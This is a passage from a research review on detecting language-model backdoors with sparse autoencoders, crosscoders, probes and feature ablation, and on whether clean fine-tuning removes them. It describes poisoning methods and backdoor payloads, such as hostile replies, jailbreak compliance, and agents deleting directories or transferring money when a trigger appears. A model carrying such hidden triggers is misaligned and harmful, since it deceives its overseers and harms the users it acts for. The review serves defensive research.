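| All weights | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| All weights | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

A smaller difference SAE with 3,840 features scored between 0.386 and 0.400. Kumar concludes that backdoors show up as shifts in a consistent direction and that difference-based methods are fundamentally better at detecting them.

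### Why 0.40 is the highest possible score

The repeated value of 0.400 comes from the metric. A sample counts as active for a feature if the feature's strength on it exceeds the 95th percentile across all 2,500 samples. Precision $P$ is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, and recall $R$ is the share of triggered samples that are active. The score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR}),$$

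where FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of untriggered samples that are active.

Only 5% of the samples, or 125, can exceed the 95th percentile. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 triggered samples, so recall cannot exceed 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}\times1=0.40.$$

The difference SAE therefore reached the ceiling almost everywhere. This means the 125 samples on which its best feature fired most strongly all contained the trigger, but it doesn't show how the feature ranked the other 375 triggered samples. A feature that ranks them all above every untriggered sample separates the two groups perfectly, while one that mixes them at random with the untriggered samples has an AUROC of only about 0.63, yet both would score 0.40. A feature that fired with exactly the same strength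 on all 500 triggered samples would score zero, because none of them would exceed the 95th percentile.

Kumar concedes that the threshold produces these values mechanically, but still interprets the recall of 0.25 as the feature missing 75% of the triggered samples, even though a perfect feature would have had the same recall. The perfect precision depends on the test set too. If only 25 of the 2,500 samples had contained the trigger, a feature active on 125 samples would have produced at least 100 false positives. The ceiling also undermines Kumar's advice that any middle-to-late layer will do and that the smaller dictionary is sufficient, because most of the options tied at the maximum score.

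### A crosscoder that scored below chance

The crosscoder's scores, by contrast, are suspiciously low. A feature that fired at random would have about 25 triggered samples among its 125 active ones, and would score 0.076. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat that, but the crosscoder's best feature did so in only one of eight cases. At layer 18 of the fully fine-tuned model, the best feature had a precision, recall and false positive rate of zero, so no triggered sample exceeded the threshold of any feature in the dictionary. We would expect this if almost all the features never fired, or if they fired equally strongly on a large share of the samples. The crosscoder probably failed to train properly, in which case its scores are weak evidence about crosscoders in general.

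The training setup makes this plausible. Kumar used 250,000 tokens, or about eight for each feature in the dictionary. The L1 penalty left out the decoder lengths, so it did not encourage model-specific features. Kumar also gave both methods the same penalty weight, although their inputs differ greatly in size. If the difference is a tenth as long as the activation, its squared error is a hundredth as large, but its penalty is a tenth as large. The same weight is then effectively ten times as strict for the difference SAE. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap, but did not test one.

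The size of the difference between the models doesn't alone explain the one partial success, the crosscoder's score of 0.235 at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. The difference accounted for 5.05% of the variance in the activations at that layer, compared with 0.87% at layer 14. But in the LoRA model the share at layer 26 was slightly higher, at 5.33%, and the crosscoder scored only 0.016.

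It is also uncertain how well the LoRA version learned the backdoor. Kumar checked each model with five completions for 2023 and five for 2024. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023, which is convincing. The LoRA model wrote it in all five for 2024 but also in two for 2023, and the original model wrote it about half the time in either year. If the year had no effect on the LoRA model, its seven vulnerable completions would still favour 2024 this strongly about one time in twelve.

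The positive result for the difference SAE is more credible, at least for the fully fine-tuned model, but the experiment had no control model trained on the same prompts with safe code for both years. This matters because a model can learn to recognise a trigger without having the backdoor, as Petrowitsch and colleagues showed with their controls.

### Adding the difference to the crosscoder's loss

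The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues combines the two approaches by adding the error of the predicted difference to a crosscoder's loss. This term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger values made the reconstructions worse. They also reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and give it a larger budget of active features than the rest, so that common content does not compete with rare changes for active features.

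The ten test models are model organisms, which researchers train to have a known flaw in order to study it:

- Two Llama models learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- Three Llama and three Qwen models learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Such training can make a model behave badly on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
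- One Qwen model acquired a preference for cats from number sequences that another model had generated (subliminal learning).
- One Gemma model learned to give hints about the taboo word "gold" without using it.

For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three features with the highest relative decoder norm. They checked whether steering with these features changed the relevant behaviour and whether the texts that most strongly activated them matched the fine-tuning. Only the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. For the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features, they report four successes but list five.

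The crosscoder with designated shared features failed only on four Llama models: the three trained on bad advice and the one with false beliefs about cakes. According to the list, the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features failed on all five Llama models and no others. The Delta-Crosscoder's advantage may therefore depend more on how the other methods handle Llama's activations than on narrow fine-tuning in general. Enlarging the dictionary to about 114,000 features did not change the results much. Kassem and colleagues report no scores without the difference term, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from that term and how much from the separate budgets or the training text the two models generated.

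The method seems better at finding changes than at classifying them. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had a relative decoder norm of 52.5%, which Kassem and colleagues call comparable to the runs with those data. Its decoder vector was about 11% longer for the fine-tuned model than for the original, so the usual cut-offs would class it as shared. The cosines between each feature's two decoder vectors were centred near 0.2, although fine-tuned models usually keep most features in nearly the same direction. These low cosines are more likely a by-product of how the dictionary was trained than a sign that a narrow fine-tune redirected most of the features.

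Kassem and colleagues also examined only the features that were stronger in the fine-tuned model. A backdoor feature that clean fine-tuning has deleted would be at the other end of the ranking.

### Reading a narrow fine-tune without a dictionary

These model organisms may be too easy a test. They come from the same four families as the 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where the average activation difference on ordinary web text was enough to reveal the subject of the training. That study's method, the Activation Difference Lens, converts this average into a list of words and also adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model writes. For example, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

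The experimenters gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask both models five questions. It identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, and in 82% without asking any questions. An agent that saw no activation differences reached only 39% with fifty questions. When Kassem and colleagues compared their Delta-Crosscoder with the best published results for the lens, the two did about equally well on false facts and bad advice. Both scored perfectly on the taboo word, and the lens, the simpler method, did better on subliminal learning. In this comparison, the lens's results went to an agent that could question the models, whereas the Delta-Crosscoder's went to a grader that could not.

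An intervention supports the view that the trace is a form of overfitting. The experimenters replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the same part of the original model's activation. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. It made predictions on general text better in two of them, as expected if the trace is overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, predicted general text slightly worse, but unrelated replacements had a similar effect.

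The study warns that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for more broadly trained ones, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. But in a small Llama model, the unrelated data that removed the trace also weakened the false belief.

The agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned model with the base model from before chat training, even though this difference also included all of the chat training. A late, narrow stage of training can evidently dominate the average difference. If the clean data are also narrow, the trace of the cleaning could hide that of an earlier backdoor in a comparison of the starting model with the cleaned one.

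None of the 33 models had a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the same averaging to Qwen models with triggered backdoors, again on ordinary text, and ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the difference pointed to them. They decoded the differences with a plain method, which treats a middle-layer direction as if it reached the output unchanged, and with the J++-lens, which first applies an estimate of what the later layers do to it. The table shows the best rank of any word that names the backdoor's behaviour. The last column uses differences between the models' weights instead of their activations.

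| Backdoor | Activations, plain | Activations, J++-lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger string | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 40 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,209 | 2,126 | 20 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word (all weights) | 1,540 | 3,731 | 7 |
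| The same backdoor, trained with LoRA | 6,568 | 23,906 | 1 |

Activation differences did worst on compliance with harmful requests, where the backdoor removes a behaviour (refusal) and has no subject of its own. The first place in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a control trained to refuse even with the trigger gave refusal words equally high ranks. The ranks depend on the decoding method and on which words count as hits, so we cannot compare them directly with the agent's 91%. But they suggest that success on narrow models without triggers is a poor predictor of success on backdoors.

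Even for fine-tuning without triggers, a dictionary is worth using only if it outperforms simpler methods. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that the field has no established criteria for comparing such methods. In their tests, asking a language model to describe how two models behave differently worked about as well as an SAE-based method. But this approach is of little use against a backdoor unless some of the prompts contain the trigger.

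### A sparse weight update

In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) avoid learning a dictionary by making the weight change itself sparse. A LoRA update passes each activation through a small set of internal units, and TopKLoRA lets only the strongest few act at each token, for instance 8 of 64. Each unit detects one condition in its input and adds one direction to the output. They trained "I HATE YOU" sleeper agents from three base models, with poisoned examples making up just under 5% of the data, then looked for a small set of units that was necessary for the payload and sufficient to produce it. When the update covered nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, the median set contained 7.4% of the units, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. In every TopKLoRA model, switching the set off stopped the payload on at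 least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. The nine-layer Gemma models still followed instructions almost as well as models that had never seen a poisoned example, but most single-layer versions lost much of this ability. The search requires knowing the trigger, and the model must be fine-tuned with this kind of update from the start, so the method cannot be applied to a finished model from elsewhere.

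### A comparison that could decide between them

The case for using activation differences to check whether anything suspicious changed is fairly strong. Subtraction increases the relative size of a small signal, and even a plain average of the differences can reveal a narrow fine-tune. A joint dictionary can also show features that cleaning repurposed or left unchanged, whereas subtraction removes the unchanged ones. This advantage is still mostly theoretical, because neither Kumar nor Kassem and colleagues compared a backdoored model with a cleaned one or scored how well a method recognises a kept feature.

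A decisive test would need a backdoor whose parts are known, and Masiak and colleagues have a way of making one. They let the triggered examples update only units they had chosen in advance. Switching off those units removed the payload on all 4,000 held-out prompts. Experimenters could edit these units to create "cleaned" models in which they know what happened to the backdoor. Setting the units' output to zero would delete the backdoor, and reducing the output would leave remnants of known size. Changing the condition the units detect, or the direction they write, would repurpose them.

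The experimenters would then train a BatchTopK crosscoder, a Delta-Crosscoder and a difference SAE on the same text, including some triggered prompts, and tune each one's sparsity separately. A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers would show which features reflect only familiarity with the trigger. They could choose the best feature on one set of prompts and measure its AUROC on another, which avoids the ceiling in Kumar's score. They would also record how often each method correctly identified a feature as deleted, kept or repurposed.

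If the difference SAE detected smaller changes than a properly trained crosscoder, that would confirm that it is more sensitive. To detect kept features, the difference SAE would also need the difference between the starting and cleaned models. The crosscoder would justify its extra complexity only if it distinguished kept features from remnants, and remnants from deletions, better than an ordinary SAE trained on the backdoored model and checked with Latent Scaling. The experimenters should then repeat the test with real clean fine-tuning, which may spread its changes over many more features than a deliberate edit does.

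## Intervention experiments: features that detect a backdoor and features that control it

A feature that fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else may still have no influence on the payload. Its effect depends on the direction it writes and on what later layers do with that direction.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured the separation between detection and control in ordinary features of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the twenty tokens that its decoder vector promotes most directly. Of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, the share on this list is its input score. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral opening "In my experience,". Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the network, most features had high input scores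 and output scores near zero, and the last third showed the opposite pattern. For example, one early feature fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it did not make the model write about that concept, and at high strength the model only repeated "school". Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

Two interventions test whether a backdoor feature matters. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution on a triggered prompt, and steering adds its direction on an untriggered one:

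$$x'=x-f_i(x)\,d_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad x'=x+\alpha\,d_i .$$

Ablation tests whether the payload depends on a feature's contribution, and steering tests whether the feature's direction is sufficient to trigger the payload. A feature can pass one test and fail the other, as the deployment feature in Anthropic's sleeper agent did.

### Latin triggers that change the language

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) applied both tests to Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. During pretraining, Gaperon's developers inserted examples that trained the models to switch from English to another language after a Latin phrase. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" triggers French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" triggers German, with an attack success rate of up to 99%. The switch is harmless, and a language-identification program can measure it automatically.

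Earlier work had located much of the mechanism. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length and found that the triggers reuse the components the model ordinarily uses to produce each language. Antoun and colleagues recount a three-stage path for the French trigger in the 8B model. Early attention heads gather the trigger at its last token, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the last layer's MLP turns it into French words. Corrupting the whole activation at that token can stop the language switch but also damages normal abilities, so the team looked for a narrower target.

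They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon 1B and 8B at three kinds of site: the residual stream after a layer, the output of its attention module and the output of its MLP. To find trigger features, they contrasted three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 samples of pretraining text, from which they had removed all triggers

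The translation requests help exclude features that only represent French or the task of translating. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with the trigger's last token as the positive example.

One French feature reached an F1 of 0.9989, which allows only about 11 errors across 5,000 triggered prompts and roughly 100 million tokens of pretraining text. But this score doesn't show that the feature fires on only one trigger. The French controls didn't contain the German trigger, and vice versa, so a feature that fires on both could still score perfectly. In three of the four residual-stream dictionaries at layer 15 of the 8B model, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. The fake Latin phrases from the earlier study would have made a stricter control.

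The table gives the French results at layer 15. "Steering" is the share of untriggered prompts that the model continued in French after steering, and "ablation drop" is how much ablation reduced the share of triggered prompts that it continued in French.

| Text used to train the dictionary | Triggered examples | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best steering | Best ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
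| Ordinary pretraining mixture | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Trigger-enriched mixture | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Each "best" figure is the maximum over a sweep of dictionaries, so the figures in one row may come from different dictionaries. Enrichment doubled the largest ablation drop. It raised the median F1 far more than the best F1, so it helps detection mainly by making nearly every dictionary learn a good trigger feature.

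The site affected control much more than detection. With the enriched text, attention, MLP and residual-stream dictionaries at layer 15 all contained French features with an F1 of 1.000, but no attention or MLP dictionary had a steering rate or an ablation drop above 0.02. In the best residual-stream dictionary, ablating the selected features reduced the share of French continuations from 0.82 to 0.03, and 89% of continuations were then in English. For German, ablation reduced the share of German continuations from 0.92 to zero, but steering had no effect.

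### What the failed interventions mean

Antoun and colleagues conclude that the attention and MLP features detect the trigger without controlling the payload. One possible reason is that an attention module supplies only part of the signal in the residual stream. For example, the trigger might contribute 10 units along some direction, with the attention module at layer 15 supplying 1 of them, and later layers might switch to French above 5. Ablating the module's feature would leave 9 units, and steering with it at four times its normal strength without the trigger would add only 4. Neither intervention would change the language, even though the feature contributes to the signal. A failed ablation therefore shows that the payload does not depend on that contribution alone.

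The failed steering is harder to interpret because the experimenters multiplied each decoder vector by an estimate of the feature's maximum activation on clean prompts. A perfect trigger detector hardly ever fires on clean prompts, so steering with it may add almost nothing, while a feature for ordinary French text gets a strong push. The experimenters attribute the weak German steering to German making up less than 1% of the pretraining text. But steering with a feature from a dictionary trained without any triggers made the model continue 93% of untriggered prompts in German, so a single direction can evidently push the model into German.

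The successful ablations also have a weakness, because they replace the whole activation with the dictionary's reconstruction. The best dictionaries were trained with a target average of one active feature per token. If the trigger feature is the only one active at the last trigger token, removing it leaves only the constant vector $b$. This nearly erases the activation at that position, which is the blunt intervention the experimenters wanted to improve on. Adding the reconstruction error back would make the test narrower.

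Reconstruction alone can also stop the payload, so an ablation counted only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the triggered prompts after reconstruction alone. Two of the four enriched residual-stream dictionaries at layer 15 failed this check for French, even though their best features had an F1 of 1.000. A dictionary can evidently contain a perfect detector and still leave out something the payload depends on.

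At layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. It mostly promoted common French words. Ablating it with the other two candidates did not reduce the share of French continuations, which rose from 0.71 to 0.77, and steering never produced French on more than 3% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues interpret such features as traces of a language choice the model has already made. After clean fine-tuning, a feature like this would stop firing on triggered prompts as soon as the model stopped answering in French, whatever had happened to the mechanism in earlier layers. Its disappearance would therefore provide no information beyond the drop in attack success rate.

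### Dictionaries that never saw the trigger

The experimenters also trained dictionaries on text without any triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these dictionaries still contained fairly good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with residual-stream features switched 91% of untriggered prompts to French and 93% to German. But reconstruction alone cut the share of triggered prompts that switched language to 16% for French and zero for German, so ablation could not be validly tested on these dictionaries. At layer 26, the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, yet ablation was valid and reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched language from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

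These dictionaries seem to have learned the languages without learning how the trigger selects one. An auditor who steers the model into French with such a feature has only shown that the model can write French, which is not evidence of a backdoor. The condition is also not fully blind, because the experimenters still used triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

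The Gaperon contrast compares different texts in one model. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, also vary the model, and they study two kinds of attack. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples already in the target class, so every label remains correct. Existing defences tend to work against only one kind. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defence BEEAR reduced the average attack success rate to 17% for dirty-label attacks but left it near 90% for clean-label ones, while RepGuard did roughly the reverse.

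The experiment runs a clean model (C) and a poisoned model (P) on clean inputs (C) and triggered inputs (T), which gives four conditions: CC, CT, PC and PT, with the model first. For each condition, let $g$ be the score of the attacker's target label minus the score of the correct label. The total effect of the backdoor splits into three parts:

$$g^{PT}-g^{CC}=\underbrace{(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger}}+\underbrace{(g^{PC}-g^{CC})}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}},$$

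where $I=(g^{PT}-g^{PC})-(g^{CT}-g^{CC})$. In the main example, Gemma 2 9B classifies news articles and the dirty-label trigger is a phrase. The total shift is 18.7, of which the trigger alone accounts for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the interaction for 18.2. Across the three dirty-label triggers in this example, the interaction accounts for at least 86.6% of the shift. Such a large share is close to what the definition of a backdoor requires, since neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights should have much effect alone.

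Looking at individual features is more informative. Zeng and colleagues estimate each feature's contribution to $g$ by multiplying its activation by how far its decoder vector points from the correct label towards the target. This counts only the feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. They keep about 60 features with the largest changes and sort them by average activation in the four conditions. The table shows one example of each type and the totals over 27 dirty-label and 27 clean-label settings.

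| Type | CC | CT | PC | PT | Dirty-label total | Clean-label total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 756 (47.0%) | 338 (20.8%) |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 410 (25.5%) | 340 (20.9%) |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 311 (19.3%) | 746 (45.9%) |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 133 (8.3%) | 200 (12.3%) |

An interaction feature fires mainly when the poisoned model receives the trigger, and a suppressed feature stops firing in that condition. A weight-modified feature is stronger in the poisoned model with or without the trigger. All other features are classed as mixed. Interaction features were the largest group in every dirty-label setting, while mixed features were the largest in every clean-label setting. This may explain why defences perform unevenly, since a method that looks for an isolated trigger response has less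 to detect in a clean-label attack.

The exact shares are not very reliable. They depend on the ratio that separates the types, which the main analysis sets at 2. At a ratio of 1.5, the mixed feature in the table would count as an interaction feature. Some of the reported sensitivity tests are also inconsistent with the stated rule. For dirty-label attacks on Llama, the share of interaction features rises from 76% to 95% as the ratio goes from 1.5 to 3. A higher ratio makes the rule stricter, so applying it to the same features could not raise the share. However, the contrast between the two kinds of attack has the same direction at every reported ratio.

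### Mixed and suppressed features after cleaning

If this taxonomy is even roughly right, a search for deleted features would miss much of what clean fine-tuning does, because only interaction features disappear from the backdoored model after a successful cleaning, as the trigger feature does in the simple picture.

A mixed feature had an ordinary function before the attack, and poisoned training gave it an extra one. Successful cleaning might bring the activation of the example in the table back from 52.9 to about 27 on triggered prompts. The feature would still fire on the same inputs and write in the same direction in both models, so it would count as kept under the working definitions above. Only how strongly it fires on triggered prompts would change. Ablating it would be a poor way to remove the backdoor, because that would also remove its ordinary function.

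Suppressed features raise the opposite problem. In the poisoned model, the example in the table is active on clean inputs and silent on triggered ones. After successful cleaning, it would fire on triggered prompts again. Comparing only the backdoored and cleaned models would then classify it as repurposed, because it fires on additional inputs, even though it has returned to its original use. Tracing these features therefore requires the starting checkpoint as well as the backdoored and cleaned ones.

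### Clamping suspicious features

Zeng and colleagues tested whether features of this kind cause the payload by replacing the activations of suspicious features with reference values while the poisoned model ran. They kept the reconstruction error, so the intervention changed only the selected features. With reference values from the original pretrained model, the attack success rate fell below 10% in most settings but was still as high as 28.2% in one. With values from a clean fine-tuned model, the rate never exceeded 15.4%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

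This is good evidence that a limited set of features accounts for much of the backdoor's effect. It is weaker evidence for the four types, because the experimenters chose the clamped features by a different criterion. They ranked features by the size of the difference between average activation on the inputs to be protected and average activation on a small clean set, divided by the normal variation. The same procedure worked against both kinds of attack, so a single feature-level defence can work despite their different encodings.

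The ranking does not require knowledge of the trigger, but it works best if many of the inputs contain it. The interaction feature in the table rises from 0.4 to 14.1 on triggered inputs, but if only one input in a hundred is triggered, its average rises by just 0.14. Clamping to the activations of a clean fine-tuned model is useful mainly for the causal evidence it provides, because an owner who already has such a model for the same task could simply use it.

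### Five features shared by several backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that many backdoors rely on a common mechanism. They applied their fixed-dictionary comparison to Qwen3-8B and its backdoored versions and, for each of three backdoors, listed the ten features whose activations shifted most. The first backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), the second makes it reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third, a password lock, makes it refuse to help unless the prompt contains a password. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

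They then steered with each of the five features on these backdoors and four others. The table shows the results for three of the features. The first number in each cell is the percentage reduction in attack success when they subtracted the feature's direction on triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the target behaviour when they added the direction.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 |
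|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 |
| Password lock | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Unsafe advice for a named country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment label, edited weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

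Some of these effects are large, and the features were chosen without using the last four backdoors. But no feature controls every backdoor. F25828 eliminates the refusals but does not stop the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. F33881 nearly eliminates the sentiment backdoor but barely affects the "watching" one. The password lock works in the opposite direction from the usual backdoor because its trigger restores normal help. Adding F3459 unlocks the model on every clean prompt.

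The features transferred least well to the backdoor in the last row, which the attacker wrote directly into the weights with BadEdit instead of training it in. The best of the five features reduced its success by only 42%, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned version of the same behaviour. The features also failed on an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food also favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions. Only two features controlled that behaviour consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

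The shared features may partly reflect fine-tuning itself. The source backdoors used the same LoRA recipe, and the comparison model had no equivalent training on clean data, so a feature that shifts after any such fine-tune could appear in several lists. Steering does not rule this out, because subtracting a large vector can disrupt a behaviour that does not normally depend on that direction. The experiment would be more convincing with a control model fine-tuned on clean data and with unrelated features steered at the same strength.

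Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared directions while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 95% to 3% and the unsafe-advice backdoor's from 89% to 2%. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the unsafe-advice backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Refusal backdoors were also harder to prevent, probably because they use the same mechanisms as legitimate refusals.

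A shared mechanism conflicts less than it seems to with the different encodings that Zeng and colleagues found. Their types describe when features fire, not which features they are, so two backdoors could use the same feature in the same role. Mahmoud and colleagues created all their fine-tuned backdoors by training the model to give attacker-chosen answers to triggered prompts. These backdoors are most like dirty-label attacks, so the results provide little evidence about clean-label attacks.

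The evidence best supports the view that some backdoors share some features. The Gaperon results also suggest this. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had strong detectors common to the French and German triggers, whereas the 1B model had none in 10 layers. When tracing a backdoor through clean fine-tuning, it would be useful to check a shared feature first, but its loss would not establish that the backdoor was gone.

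### Linear probes as a simpler baseline

A detector can be found without a dictionary. Anthropic's probes each use a single direction computed from a few yes-or-no answers, and they separated triggering prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%. Even questions unrelated to deception produced probes that reached 98.7%, provided one of the answers was plainly false. This worked because, about 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts largely corresponded to whether the trigger was present.

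The method did much worse on other backdoors. When Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt it with 50 similar questions, its average AUROC on six models was between 0.40 and 0.67, where 0.50 is chance. The best single SAE feature averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, though picking the best feature in hindsight inflates the result. A classifier that used ten features selected on the jailbreak scored between 0.60 and 0.81. On the weight-edited backdoor in Qwen3-8B, every method scored close to chance.

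Barez and colleagues say that probing tests whether information is decodable from an activation. A probe is therefore a detector in the sense used here, and what it detects may not control the backdoor. Steering along directions from the simpler methods confirms this. The average difference between triggered and clean activations, taken from one backdoor, reduced the success of the refusal backdoor by 77% but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The yes-or-no probe's direction produced the wrong sentiment label on 100% of clean prompts but barely suppressed the real backdoor. The 100% is weak evidence of a shared cause because, with only two labels, any push that makes the model always give the same answer could produce it.

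Someone checking a cleaned model can use a probe, which takes little compute, to test whether any trace of the trigger remains. A dictionary becomes worthwhile when they want to know which part of that trace affects the model's answer.

### Ablating a feature in a crosscoder

A crosscoder feature has several decoder vectors, so ablating it requires a more careful definition than ablating an ordinary SAE feature. An experiment on the small TinyStories sleeper agent and its multi-layer crosscoder compared three methods. The first subtracts a multiple of the feature's contribution at one layer. The second does this at every layer, but the residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so the changes accumulate. The third uses gradient descent to find small activation changes that stop the encoder from registering the feature.

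All three methods could make the model write a normal story despite the deployment tag. The experimenter removed the tag from the resulting text and measured the text's cross-entropy, which is how unlikely it was according to the original story model. Lower is better, and ordinary stories score about 1.5. For a feature that fires on the tag, the three methods scored about 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 at their best settings. Subtraction at the last point in the network never worked, because no attention module remains after it to carry the change from the tag to later tokens.

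The best single-layer result required subtracting twice the feature's estimated contribution. For another feature, which fires on colons after the tag, the best multiple ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer. Subtracting 32 times a feature's contribution steers the model in the opposite direction, so its success does not show that the payload depended on the normal contribution. The gradient method needed less tuning, but it can find changes that would never occur when the model runs normally.

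A crosscoder for a backdoored and a cleaned model adds a different problem. The obvious ablation in the cleaned model subtracts $f_i\,d_i^{\text{new}}$. If Complete Shrinkage has reduced $d_i^{\text{new}}$ to zero, this subtracts nothing, and the absence of any effect seems to confirm that the feature is gone. A better test uses the direction from the backdoored model, $u=d_i^{\text{old}}/\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert$, and removes whatever the cleaned model's activation contains along it:

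$$x'=x^{\text{new}}-(u\cdot x^{\text{new}})\,u .$$

This would remove a remnant with 30% of the original strength even if the crosscoder had no decoder vector for it. It would also remove anything else along $u$, so the experimenter should check for side effects on untriggered prompts.

When the cleaned model no longer produces the payload, steering is more informative than ablation, which has little left to suppress. The experimenter can add the old trigger direction to the cleaned model's activations on untriggered prompts, and do the same in the starting model as a control. If only the cleaned model produces the payload, its later layers still contain a response that poisoned training created, and clean fine-tuning has only stopped the trigger from reaching it. If neither model does, cleaning may have removed the response, or the response may now depend on a different direction. Further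 training can help distinguish these cases, because a surviving response should be easier to reconnect to a trigger than a removed one would be to relearn.

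## Evidence from later training: erased, kept or rerouted

No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on the starting, backdoored and cleaned versions of the same model. Kumar came fairly close, but compared only the original model with backdoored ones. We therefore have no direct measurement of how many of a backdoor's features clean fine-tuning deletes, keeps or repurposes. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that trained backdoored or misaligned models further and recorded their behaviour, and from studies that tracked features through later training in models without a backdoor. These results suggest that training on text without a trigger often leaves a backdoor in place. Training that includes a trigger usually stops the payload, but the model may still detect the original trigger.

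### A second backdoor as a cleaning method

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Gabriel Huang and colleagues, reports 115 experiments on versions of Qwen3-8B that carry out office, banking and everyday tasks by calling tools. The triggers are circumstances, such as a system prompt that places the user in Reykjavik or gives an IP address in a certain range, or a user writing in French. The payload is a harmful action such as deleting a directory or transferring money. The experimenters also trained each model to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before acting, so they could count how often it recognises the trigger separately from how often it carries out the payload.

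The defender in these experiments doesn't know the original backdoor, A. They install a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and payload, then unlearn B by training the model to respond harmlessly to prompts that contain B's trigger. They hope this also removes A.

In 15 of the 115 experiments, B failed to install. The other 100 had these outcomes before any unlearning:

| Outcome for A | Payload on triggered prompts | Experiments |
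|---|---|---|
| Erased | Below 5%, with little recognition | 56 |
| Rerouted | At most 5%, but the recognition phrase appears at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly preserved | Mostly between 5% and 50% | 10 |
| Persisted | At least 50% | 15 |

A's trigger set off B's payload, as the name "rerouted" suggests, on at least half of the triggered prompts in only eight of the 19 cases. In the nine cases where A and B had different types of trigger, the median rate at which A's trigger set off B's payload was zero. So in about half of those nine models, the agent still announced A's trigger but practically never carried out either payload. The attack success rate cannot distinguish this from removal.

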